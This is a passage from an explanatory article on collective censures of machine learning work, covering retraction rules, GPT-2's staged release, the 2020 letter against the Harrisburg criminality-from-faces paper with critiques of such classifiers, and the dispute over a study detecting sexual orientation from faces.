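# Petitions and open letters condemning specific machine learning papers and models

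## How machine learning work is published, and what a collective censure can reach

In June 2020 a large group of researchers signed a public letter against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. In June 2022 a group of AI researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive web forum.

Both documents are collective censures, in which many members of a professional community sign a public statement condemning a particular piece of work or its makers. Most criticism among scientists is ordinary peer criticism, in which somebody writes a rebuttal arguing that a result is wrong and leaves readers to decide. A censure adds the standing of the profession, and its signatories usually want somebody to act. Signatories to a boycott go further and pledge to withhold their own cooperation (reviewing,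 submitting papers, visiting) until someone meets a demand. A general policy appeal, such as a call for a law on face recognition, need not name any particular work. These categories can overlap in a single document, since a letter may condemn one paper and also ask for new rules for the whole field.

A petition or open letter cannot remove a paper or model by itself. It takes effect only if the authors give way or a gatekeeper acts. Gatekeepers are the publishers, conferences, universities and hosting platforms that can stop or undo a work's circulation. How much they can do depends on how far the work has already spread.

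### The path of a paper

A university can intervene before a paper exists. Its review committee grants or refuses ethics approval, which is the institution's permission for research involving people or their data. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that such review is common in biomedical and behavioural research but hard to copy in AI, where much of the work develops very general capabilities with many possible uses.

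Machine learning papers commonly appear first as preprints, posted online before peer review or without it, usually on arXiv. CERN Courier (2026) describes the server as having long been the main channel for circulating papers before review in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its moderators screen submissions and have recently become stricter. Computer scientists submitting review articles or position papers must now prove that a journal or conference has already accepted the piece, The Decoder reported, and authors who upload unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. These rules address a flood of poor, machine-generated text and do not cover competent-looking papers that might do harm.

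arXiv has deliberately limited its own power to remove a preprint once it is public. Its policy in *Submission Version Availability* treats every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record. An author may withdraw a paper, and arXiv may withdraw one that breaks its rules, but a withdrawal only adds a new version that gives the reason. The earlier versions stay online in full. arXiv considers removing a paper outright only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. Withdrawals are not rare, and Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) assembled a dataset of more than 14,000 of them. A petition that gets a preprint withdrawn therefore adds a notice to the paper, but anyone can still read the earlier versions.

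The next step is peer review, in which journal editors or conference chairs send the paper to other specialists, who recommend acceptance or rejection. In machine learning, the most sought-after outlets are annual conferences such as NeurIPS, which publish accepted papers as proceedings. Journals and book series publish much of the rest. Rejection is the easiest power for an editor or chair to use, because they need only conclude that the paper is not good enough and do not have to prove misconduct. Its effect is limited, however, because the authors can submit the same manuscript elsewhere the next day and any preprint remains available.

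After publication, the main tool is retraction, a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Under *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a retracted article should remain public with a clear label.

### The path of a model

A trained model is a file of numbers. Producing one from scratch takes a great deal of computing power. Fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, takes far less. The maker can keep the file and let people use the model through a website, or upload the file to a hosting platform for anyone to download. The best-known hosting platform is Hugging Face.

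Anyone can upload a model without prior review, so the platform mostly acts afterwards. It can gate the model, which limits the files to people who request access and accept conditions. It can also disable downloads or remove the model's page. These measures limit or stop later downloads, but people who already have copies can still run them, alter them and upload them elsewhere. Published methods are just as hard to recall, because a competent reader with enough computing power can use a description of the training data and procedure to rebuild something close to the original.

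A developer that never releases a model's weights can switch the model off for every user at once. No outside editor or hosting platform can force it to do so, so the signatories of a censure have to address the company itself or a government.

### When a publisher may retract

Many scholarly publishers follow the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. COPE is not a regulator, as its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, stressed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026). However, that year it brought back a code of conduct with mandatory standards for its members. COPE writes its retraction guidance for editors, and machine learning conferences have their own committees and rules.

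COPE's current *Retraction guidelines*, dated 4 September 2025, say that the purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". The publisher may investigate and make a recommendation, but the editor makes the final decision unless they have a conflict of interest. COPE wants to keep business interests out of the decision. Whether the authors meant to deceive is a separate matter, which Ridgway assigned to their university.

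Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the grounds for retraction. An editor may retract a paper on clear evidence that its findings are unreliable or misrepresented, for instance through fraud or undisclosed use of AI. Clear evidence of misconduct also suffices, which covers plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research, compromised peer review and failure to disclose a major conflict of interest. Two further grounds are unverifiable authorship and, for review articles, conclusions that rest on work since corrected or retracted. The list in force in 2020 and 2022 was shorter but similar in substance. COPE (2020) named unreliable findings, plagiarism, redundant publication, unauthorised use of material or data, serious legal problems and unethical research. Much of what COPE added in 2025 concerns paper mills,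 businesses that sell fraudulent papers, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

Some of the complaints people tend to make in open letters fit COPE's grounds for retraction. The complaint that a method cannot show what its authors claim fits the ground of unreliable findings, if the evidence is clear enough. The complaint that researchers experimented on people without their consent fits the ground of unethical research. But the complaint that police forces or governments will misuse a result has no obvious place on the list. If a study is sound and its authors conducted it properly, COPE does not list dangerous applications as a reason to retract it. A publisher may adopt stricter rules.

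Public pressure is not a ground for retraction. In May 2025 COPE declared that "undue influence by any political, corporate or social entity" violates editorial independence and academic freedom, in a statement that Smith (2025) forwarded to a mailing list of journal editors in *COPE Statement on statement on external interference with editorial independence*. In another position from that year, noted in Open Pharma's *Weekly digest*, COPE also called for keeping editorial decisions separate from "commercial, political, and societal influence". The word "undue" is important, since COPE plainly does not mean that editors should ignore outsiders who bring evidence. Its 2025 guidelines even allow a retraction notice to name the third party who raised the concern.

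In one case that COPE published without naming the journal, an article described alleged partnerships between a soft drinks brand and several health organisations. A month later, nutrition bodies named in the article began writing to the editor-in-chief to demand a retraction, calling the methodology "weak and inaccurate". The editor offered them a published letter or an online comment. When they wrote again, the editor obtained two new reviews from public health experts. Both reviewers found weaknesses but not sufficient grounds for retraction, so the journal declined to retract. The COPE council members who advised on the case thought the journal had done all it reasonably could. In COPE's *Request by organisation to retract article and publish expression of concern*, its forum of members likewise saw no case for retraction and recommended that the journal publish the exchange. The parallel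 with a censure is imperfect, since the nutrition bodies were defending their own reputations, but their repeated demands did lead to a second review, and the journal based its decision on what the reviewers found.

An editor who is unsure can publish an expression of concern instead of a retraction, to warn readers of a credible problem while someone investigates it. COPE recommends doing this when the investigation will take some time, such as several months. Once convinced, the editor should retract the paper as soon as possible, without waiting for the authors to cooperate or for a university to finish its inquiry. Retraction is slower in practice, according to Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has identified many problematic papers. He told Retraction Watch that a notice can take many months to appear even after the decision, and he thought COPE's new wording on timing was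 too vague to change that.

The timing of a letter matters because an editor can reject a paper under review on judgement alone, but needs clear evidence of one of COPE's grounds to retract it after publication.

### Openness, and the exception of GPT-2

COPE's rules come from scholarly publishing in general. Machine learning itself had few agreed rules on harmful work when the letters of 2020 and 2022 appeared, mainly because the field prized openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the growing number of conferences that wanted open reviews and public code. They contrast AI with biology, where specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, and with computer security, where researchers have established procedures for responsibly disclosing the flaws they find. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible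 AI (2018) recommends restricting publication when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, but it also says that AI research should remain open and accessible to all.

The first prominent exception came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to fake news articles, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, it in effect gated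 access by hand, letting four research institutions study misuse, bias and detection early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

Some researchers welcomed the conversation, but others were scathing. Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a way to get publicity. The charge of futility had some merit. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and planned to publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Students at Brown University built a similar model and did publish it, partly to show that they could. Private persuasion stopped one replicator from publishing, without any public letter, but it made little difference to what the public could get because another group published its model. Solaiman and colleagues, most of them OpenAI staff, conceded that secrecy was no longer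 a valid strategy once the company had described the model and released a smaller version.

It is hard to tell whether the delay did any good. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse, but no sign that the people discussing it had the skill or plans to carry it out. Its staff admitted that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. The absence of visible misuse could also mean that the danger was small to begin with.

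Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute the dispute more to different beliefs than to different values. People disagree about the risks, which include both misuse and a few rich laboratories keeping the important models to themselves. They disagree about whether restricting release works, since a rival may release the same thing anyway, though even a short delay can give others time to build defences. They also disagree about how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive, and those who expect them soon have reason to practise restraint early, on models that hardly need it. The disagreement about whether restriction works is the most relevant to a censure of a released model, because the signatories are asking a gatekeeper to restrict something that others may be able to copy or rebuild.

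Formal rules had only begun to appear by the time of the first letter. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) found that the field's norms were fragmented and often contradictory, and that peer-reviewed journals usually judged submissions on scientific merit alone. NeurIPS had just started to require a statement of broader impact with each paper, and another large conference, ICLR, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. Release practices have since diverged. In 2026, many developers of the most capable models keep the model files private and sell access, while others publish theirs for anyone to download.

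### What to ask of each case

The withdrawal of a paper or model after a letter condemns it does not prove that the letter caused the withdrawal. The Montreal institute, for example, described the episode of June 2020 as researchers exerting external pressure on Springer, the publisher, to withdraw the criminality paper. That description leaves open whether Springer had already made its decision. A publisher's or editor's own explanation does not settle the matter either, since an editor who cites a failed peer review may also have considered the signatures.

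To judge what a censure achieved, we therefore need to know whom the signatories addressed, whether that person or body had the power to stop or undo anything, and what the signatories demanded. We also need to know what happened to the work, whether that decision came before or after the letter, and what reason the gatekeeper gave.

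## The 2020 letter against predicting criminality from faces

On 5 May 2020 Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, issued a press release headlined "HU facial recognition software predicts criminality". It described *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*, a paper by two Harrisburg professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian, and Jonathan Korn, a PhD student and former New York police officer. The university claimed that the software could predict from a picture of a face whether somebody was a criminal, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". It presented the software as a tool for the police and said that the paper would appear in a book series published by Springer Nature. Improbable Research reproduced the release the next day in *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020).

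The university had deleted the release by 7 May after a backlash, according to Business Insider's *Researchers said their 'unbiased' facial recognition could identify potential future criminals* (2020). In a replacement statement, quoted in the BBC's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias*, the university said that the faculty involved had asked for its removal and were updating the paper "to address concerns".

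In May, Theodora Dryer, a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute in New York, tweeted a call for a joint response to the paper, and other scholars began drafting an open letter in a shared online document. They became the Coalition for Critical Technology, whose website credits more than twenty contributors and six editors: NM Amadeo, Chelsea Barabas, Audrey Beard, Dryer, Beth Semel and Sonja Solomun. Beard said in the Radical AI podcast episode *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline* that the editors had worked on the letter for about twenty hours a week for five weeks. They dated it 22 June, addressed it to Springer's editorial committee and announced it on Twitter on 23 June, calling the research "Physiognomy 2.0", after the discredited practice of reading character from the face.

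The signatories made three demands, which Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality is inherently discriminatory* quotes. They wanted the review committee to publicly withdraw its offer to publish the paper and explain how it had evaluated the work. They wanted Springer to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality and acknowledge that it had encouraged such research in the past. They also wanted all publishers not to publish similar studies. Only the first demand concerned the Harrisburg paper. Barabas explained the wider aim in MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), saying that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it".

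The letter gained signatures quickly. An early Biometric Update report, *Scientists, sociologists speak out against biometrics research that allegedly predicts criminals*, counted over 500 signatories, including Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, all well known for their work on bias in face recognition. VICE reported more than 1,000 and the BBC 1,700. The count had reached 2,435 when Beard and Solomun recorded their interview with Radical AI later that year.

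Springer first tweeted, without giving details, that it would not publish the paper. It then told MIT Technology Review that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer planned to publish, and that the paper had failed peer review. Finally, it issued a statement saying it had "at no time" accepted the paper. According to the statement, the editor of the book series decided on 16 June to reject the paper and officially told the authors on 22 June.

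### Who or what stopped the paper

If Springer's dates are right, the editor rejected the paper six days before the date on the letter and a week before the public could read it, so the letter did not cause the rejection. Some early coverage suggested otherwise. MyJoyOnline's version of the BBC story, *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*, said Springer announced its decision "following the outcry". The announcement did come after the outcry, but by Springer's account the editor had already made the decision.

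Springer is the only source for the dates, and it had a reason to prefer an account in which peer review worked to one in which it gave in to a petition. It did not publish the reviews. Its account also does not explain why Harrisburg announced in May that the paper would appear in the series. Springer referred to rejecting the "final paper", so the conference may have provisionally accepted an earlier version before the series editor made the final decision, but this is a guess. However, none of the sources contradicts the dates, and the letter's organisers did not dispute them in their interview. Beard made a point of telling listeners that Springer had never published the paper.

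The effect of the outcry in May is harder to assess. It almost certainly led to the press release being removed within about two days, and it prompted the authors to start revising. It may also have influenced the editor and the reviewers, who were considering the paper while journalists and researchers publicly mocked its claims. By mid-June, pressure had also grown for other reasons. Protests against racism had spread across the United States and beyond after the police killing of George Floyd, and in the week of 8 June IBM, Microsoft and Amazon each announced that they would end or partly suspend their face recognition products. An editor deciding on the paper on 16 June would almost certainly have known about these events. However, a competent reviewer unaware of the controversy would also have had good grounds to reject a paper making such claims, as the research on similar papers shows.

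The letter itself had smaller effects. It led Springer to state publicly that it would not publish the paper, which would have made it awkward for another Springer editor to accept a revised version. It also brought computer scientists together with sociologists, historians and lawyers. Beard told Radical AI that after the letter at least one researcher had publicly expressed regret for similar past work, and that this alone would make the letter a partial success.

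Solomun said in the same interview that none of the demands had been "fully met". Springer did not publish the paper, but it never explained how it had evaluated the paper, beyond saying that the peer review had been thorough. It issued no statement condemning the use of criminal justice statistics and did not acknowledge its own past role. Springer could not meet the third demand, because it was addressed to every publisher.

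### How a program can score 90% without detecting criminals

Few people outside the review have been able to check the Harrisburg paper. The university and one of the authors refused to give MIT Technology Review a copy. The scientific case against it therefore rests on published papers that made the same kind of claim.

The idea of predicting criminality from faces goes back to the nineteenth century, when Cesare Lombroso, founder of the Positivist school of criminology, held that criminals were born rather than made and that facial measurements could identify them. Later scholars discredited his work because he had not compared criminals with a valid control group of similar people who were not criminals. The modern papers do include a comparison group, but making the two groups comparable has proved difficult.

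In November 2016 Wu and Zhang, two computer scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, posted a preprint called *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*. They later reissued it with a reply to their critics as *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016). For the study they collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. The 1,126 photographs of supposed non-criminals came from the web, and the other 730 showed supposed criminals. Police had published 330 of these as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. The abstract describes all 730 men as convicted, although a wanted suspect has usually not yet stood trial.

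Wu and Zhang cropped each photograph to the face, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, turned it grey and evened out the brightness. They then trained four kinds of classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category:

- Logistic regression combines measurements of the face into a probability.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each face the label most common among the faces that resemble it most.
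- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups.
- A convolutional neural network works directly from the pixels and finds useful patterns for itself.

They tested each program by splitting the photographs into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had served as the test. The neural network did best, sorting 89.51% of the photographs correctly. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have scored about 61%, because non-criminals made up that share of the photographs.

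The authors tried to rule out other explanations. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not just memorised a small set of pictures. They also added visual noise to mask any traces left by particular cameras. The neural network's accuracy dropped to about 77% at the higher noise level, still well above 61%. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth scored between 79% and 84% without noise and lost little accuracy when it was added.

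These checks make it likely that the two sets of photographs differed in more than their camera traces, but they cannot show that the difference was related to crime. The features that best separated the groups were the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. Two of those three change when a person smiles. Critics suggested that the program had learned to detect smiling. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, although they found the non-criminal faces "somewhat more relaxed". Wu and Zhang had controlled for obvious expressions but not for faint ones. Most of the non-criminals also had a reason to look pleasant. Wu and Zhang disclosed that organisations such as estate agents and law firms had photographed these men for the organisations' websites,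 whereas the criminals' photographs were government-issued.

In their reply, the authors also conceded that they had no information about the men's income or class, and that they expected their classifiers to do worse if they could control for it. They called it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. They regretted using the word physiognomy, which they had chosen as the closest English term for a Chinese folk practice. They strongly opposed any practical use of their method, and insisted that they had only wanted to know whether a machine could acquire the first impressions that people form of strangers. But their paper makes a much larger claim, that the results "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces.

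*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest analysis of the problem. It was submitted on 4 June 2020, before either the rejection or the letter, and *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* published it in December. Its main example is a paper published earlier that year in the *Journal of Big Data*, also a Springer journal. That paper reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals with 97% accuracy.

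The *Journal of Big Data* paper used 5,000 faces for each group. The "criminals" were police mugshots from a collection distributed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the "non-criminals" came from five other collections that researchers use to test face recognition. The paper's researchers made all the images grey and the same size, but Bowyer and colleagues listed the differences that remained. The mugshots were printed photographs later digitised with one model of Kodak camera, while the other pictures showed live people photographed with various cameras. The mugshots were stored in a file format that preserves every pixel, and the others in one that discards some detail. The mugshots had always been grey, while the researchers had converted the others from colour. Each difference matched the labels perfectly, so a network could score very highly by recognising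 any of them and ignoring the face.

The mugshot paper acknowledged that the two groups came from different sources and that this "might have slightly contributed" to the result. Bowyer and colleagues thought it far more likely that the network had used only the differences between the sources.

They then trained a simple classifier of their own to distinguish 1,721 mugshots in the NIST collection from 1,721 faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. The classifier used only a summary of the edge directions in each part of the picture. It sorted 95.86% of the test images correctly, close to the published 97%. They also gave it 689 faces from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects they expected to include almost no convicted criminals. It labelled 63% of these faces criminal.

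The experiment shows that a simple program can reach similar accuracy from the source of the pictures alone, and that testing on a fresh collection takes little effort and exposes the mistake. It does not prove what the network in the *Journal of Big Data* had learned, because Bowyer's team used a different method and different non-criminal faces. None of the papers claiming to detect criminality had included such a test. Bowyer's team proposed that reviewers reject any such paper in which each label comes from a different source of images. They suggested that researchers who still wanted to pursue the question compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

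In a fairer test, a researcher at Cornell University had people judge photographs that all came from the same source, and they did slightly better than chance. Bowyer's team note that the researcher attributed much of this to things other than the face and warned against using the results in criminal justice. There may be a faint signal when the photographs share a source, but it doesn't support accuracy anywhere near 90%.

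They also argue that the task makes no sense. Suppose somebody photographs the same man before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he does it, in prison, and after his release. A researcher who labels all the photographs "criminal" has to believe in born criminals. If he labels only the later ones, he has to believe that forming an intention, committing the act or hearing a verdict changes a face. The law can also change while the face stays the same, as when an American state legalises cannabis.

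This argument works well against the claim that a machine can detect criminality as a fixed trait, but less well against the weaker claim that people with certain faces are more likely to be convicted. That could be true because, for instance, police and juries are harder on people who look a certain way. Psychologists have found that people largely agree about which faces look trustworthy, but this doesn't show that their judgments are accurate. A program that predicted convictions from faces in a fair test might therefore have learned the prejudices of the courts.

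### Why 80% accuracy would still flag mostly innocent people

Even if the Harrisburg software worked as the university had claimed, its usefulness would depend on the base rate, the share of offenders in the population.

As an illustration, with numbers chosen for simplicity, imagine that the police scan 100,000 people, of whom 1%, or 1,000, are offenders. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of offenders, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it clears 80% of everybody else. It flags 800 offenders and misses 200. It also flags 20% of the 99,000 people who are not offenders, which is 19,800. In total it flags 20,600 people, and the share of them who are offenders is

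800 / 20,600 ≈ 3.9%.

More than 96% of the people flagged would be innocent. Software that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate in this population, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a tool is useful to the police.

Wu and Zhang did a similar calculation to argue that the alarm about their paper was exaggerated. They put the share of criminals at 0.36%, their figure for the crime rate in China, and assumed that their classifier flagged 89% of criminals and 7% of non-criminals. On those numbers, a man it flagged would have a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They blamed journalists for ignoring this. But the result also means that anyone who used such a system would mostly investigate innocent people.

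In the example, a flagged person is almost four times as likely to be an offender as a person picked at random. Doctors use screening tests with similar odds because they can follow a positive result with a better test, but it is hard to see what follow-up the police could use. They could put the 20,600 flagged people under surveillance, but most of them would have committed no crime and been flagged only because of their faces or, on Bowyer's analysis, the kind of photograph used.

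### The letter's argument about arrests and convictions

The signatories called the scientific premises and methods unsound, but they objected mainly to the labels. In a passage that VICE quotes, they wrote that records of arrests and convictions reflect "who police choose to arrest" and how judges choose to rule. A program trained on those records learns to predict how the justice system will treat somebody rather than what that person will do. If the police stop black people more often for the same conduct, the program will associate black faces with crime, and its users will mistake its output for an objective finding.

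The two objections are independent. The labels would still come from the police and the courts if the photographs were perfectly matched, like those of Bowyer's twins, and the mugshots would still differ from the other pictures in file format and camera if the justice system were perfectly fair. A careful researcher can fix the photographs, but the letter's organisers said that better data could not fix the labels, because in their view the criminal justice system is itself founded on racist ideas about criminality.

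Bowyer and colleagues offer some support for the concern about labels. A mugshot records an arrest, not a conviction, and the documentation for the NIST collection does not contain the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty". Convictions are imperfect labels too. About 95% of US convictions follow a plea deal, and 15% of people later exonerated had pleaded guilty.

The letter went further than this evidence. Its signatories held that no system for predicting criminality could be free of racial bias, "because the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". That is a strong argument about American arrest data but less convincing as a universal claim. All the men in the 2016 study were Chinese, so the more obvious danger there was class bias, which Wu and Zhang admitted they could not control for. They also rejected the pessimism behind this claim. They argued that trained experts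 could produce objective labels and that machine learning could even help to detect human prejudice, but they did not explain how to obtain verdicts unaffected by the appearance of the accused.

The choice of argument may have affected the letter's reach. Beard told Radical AI that some senior academics and industry figures hesitated to sign because they thought the claims might be valid in some circumstances, and that most of the resistance came from computer scientists. Others treated the paper as a single bad study, which was the reading the organisers wanted to avoid. An argument about file formats and camera models might have persuaded more of these people, but it would not have supported the organisers' larger case against AI in policing.

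### The retraction of a similar paper

On 30 June 2020, eight days after the date on the letter, the *Journal of Big Data* retracted the paper that had claimed 97% accuracy. The only reason Hashemi and Hall (2020) gave in *Retraction Note* was that they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before starting a study that used human biometric data (measurements of people's bodies). Both agreed to the retraction.

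The notice contains nothing about the camera, the file formats, the 97% or the idea that faces reveal criminals. An editor can establish a lack of ethics approval more easily than unreliable findings, because it only requires asking the authors one question, with no argument about statistics. But relying on that ground left the scientific claim formally uncorrected. A reader who sees only the notice could conclude that the result was sound and only ethics approval was missing, and another team could repeat the experiment with approval.

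The letter may have hastened the retraction, but only the timing supports this. Both papers had the same publisher, which the signatories had asked to acknowledge its past role in such research. Other people, however, had noticed the retracted paper well before the letter. By 11 May, a reader had pointed it out to Improbable Research as a study in "similar territory" to Harrisburg's. Bowyer's team were writing their critique by early June, and one of the paper's authors told them about the agreement to retract while their article was under review. Neither the retraction notice nor any account of the letter identifies who first raised the question of ethics approval.

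### The objection from academic freedom

Harrisburg University said that it supported academic freedom, but added that research by its staff "does not necessarily reflect the views and goals of this university". Wu and Zhang had defended academic freedom more forcefully a few years earlier. They saw their question as a matter of scientific curiosity, complained that critics had grouped them with infamous racists, and asked whether scholars should give up knowledge "for any shade of populism".

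The objection has some force. Scientists normally find out that a claim is false after someone publishes it with evidence and others try to rebut it. Bowyer's team could rebut the mugshot paper because they could read it, but nobody can read the Harrisburg paper. The signatories were also condemning a paper that the public knew only from a press release. Their third demand covered a whole class of studies, which would presumably include a careful experiment with twins. That experiment would probably show that the effect disappears, and publishing the result would be useful.

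Defenders of the letter can reply that academic freedom protects a researcher's right to study a question but does not oblige a publisher to print the results. Publishers routinely reject papers, and the Harrisburg authors remained free to post their manuscript online. Solomun argued that publication is part of the harm, because a respected publisher's name makes the claim look credible and helps create demand for the technology. The university had advertised the software to the police before anybody had publicly reviewed the paper. A mistake would also harm people whom the police wrongly suspect, who have no part in the academic debate.

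This reply makes a convincing case for the first demand but not for the third, because the harm comes from flawed studies that look sound, and a publisher can reject those without banning the subject. The rule Bowyer's team proposed would have excluded the mugshot paper and probably the 2016 one, and it applies equally to harmless topics. The team cite Lopez and colleagues, who had pointed out a similar flaw in a data set for recognising family members from photographs. The two faces in each related pair had been cropped from the same original image.

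### What happened afterwards

Harrisburg's researchers had said that they were updating their paper, but no published version seems to have appeared.

Similar work continued. After the criticism of the 2016 preprint, Wu went on to a study that inferred women's personality traits from their photographs, according to Undark's *Facing Facts*. In *A Data-Theoretic Approach to Identifying Violent Facial Expressions in Social Crime Contexts*, a preprint posted in August 2023, Paul (2023) claimed to have built a neural network that can detect from a person's expression whether they intend to commit a crime. He used very little data, all from one geographic region, and claimed that it could represent the people of the whole region. In March 2024, a journal published another paper on predicting "criminal tendency" from facial expressions with the same type of network. The 2020 letter had no power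 over either paper, because the preprint needed no publisher and the journal had made no promise to Springer's critics.

The European Union has since restricted such systems. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody. A tool that worked as Harrisburg described, with a face as its only input, would very likely be banned.

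The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. A police force that combined a face score with a record of previous offences could argue that its prediction had another basis, although courts may not accept a token addition. The article also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. Predictions about places rather than people are mostly outside its scope. The Act does not cover systems developed and used only for scientific research, and it does not regulate what journals print. A researcher in the EU may therefore still train a network on mugshots and publish its accuracy, which is the work the 2020 signatories had asked publishers to stop supporting.

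## Two other disputes over face analysis: sexual orientation and ethnicity

Three years before the Harrisburg press release, Yilun Wang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Michal Kosinski, who taught organisational behaviour there, faced a similar uproar for claiming that a program could tell gay people from straight people by their faces. The Economist put the study on its cover in September 2017, and the paper was published despite the uproar. Yves Moreau, a computational geneticist at KU Leuven in Belgium, has spent years complaining to publishers about papers that sort Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China by face or DNA. The publishers have retracted many of the DNA papers but few of those about faces.

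### Sorting dating photographs

*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used photographs posted publicly on a dating site. According to KQED, the researchers sifted through 130,741 pictures. They analysed more than 35,000 of these and inferred each person's orientation from the gender of the partners they were seeking. An existing neural network turned each face into a list of numbers. A logistic regression, one of the methods in Wu and Zhang's criminality study, then combined the numbers into a probability that the person was gay.

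The program used a single photograph to distinguish gay from straight men in 81% of cases and gay from straight women in 74%, according to the authors' summary in San Jose Inside's *Controversial Study Links Facial Features to Sexual Orientation*. The New Yorker later gave 71% for women and reported that human judges picked the gay man 61% of the time and the gay woman 54%.

These figures come from a test in which the program received two photographs, one of a gay man and one of a straight man, and had to judge which was more likely to be gay. Guessing would be right half the time. Anyone using the program on the public would have no such pairs and would have to choose a cut-off score. The results would then depend on how many of the people scored were gay, as with the Harrisburg software.

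As an illustration, suppose that the scores of gay men and of straight men each follow a bell curve of the same width. A success rate of 81% in pairs then puts the two averages about 1.24 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). With the cut-off at the average score for gay men, the program would flag half of the gay men and just under 11% of the straight men. Among 1,000 men, of whom 50 are gay, it would flag 25 gay men and about 102 straight ones. The share of flagged men who are gay would be

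25 / (25 + 102) ≈ 20%.

Four in five of the men the program flagged would be straight, and it would miss half of the gay men. But a government that persecutes gay people might accept that many mistakes, so the program could still do harm.

The photographs are another reason for caution. People choose dating-site pictures to attract a particular kind of partner, which they have no reason to do with a passport photo. The people in the study were also white and open enough about their orientation to state it on a profile. Accuracy could be much lower for other people in other kinds of photographs.

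### Dangerous, false or both

GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American LGBTQ advocacy groups, condemned the study in a joint statement on 8 September 2017. AI researchers and sociologists soon criticized the study too, but the statement was not a collective censure by a profession. Thorpe reported in *This AI Claims To Be Able To Tell If You're Gay* that the groups called on Stanford and "responsible" media to debunk the study. The journal that was about to publish the paper could have stopped it more directly than Stanford or the media could.

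The groups called the study "dangerous" and "junk science", according to The Advocate's *'Gaydar' AI Researchers Accuse HRC, GLAAD of 'Smear Campaign'*. They objected that it made inaccurate assumptions and included no non-white people, as quoted in GCN's *LGBT+ Rights Groups Warn Of Dangers Posed By Gay Facial Recognition AI*. Jim Halloran, GLAAD's chief digital officer, said technology could not identify anyone's sexual orientation. He said the program had found a pattern among "a small subset of out white gay and lesbian people on dating sites".

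The groups wrongly objected that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Inside Higher Ed pointed out that it had passed peer review and was forthcoming in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which made the objection easy for the authors to rebut.

Their main defence was that they were warning people. In a statement on the Stanford Graduate School of Business website, they said they had built no harmful tool and had only shown what existing tools could reveal: "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it." Critics had called the paper both false and dangerous, which suited this defence. If the program did not work, the researchers argued, they had merely raised a false alarm, and if it did work, the advocacy groups were dismissing a warning that gay people needed. Kosinski said he hoped the paper was wrong, but that "only replication and science can debunk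 it".

Critics can consistently call a detector both ineffective and dangerous, because one that does not work is still dangerous if the police believe it does. But the groups had flatly denied that such detection was possible, which made it harder for them to discuss a program that worked somewhat better than chance.

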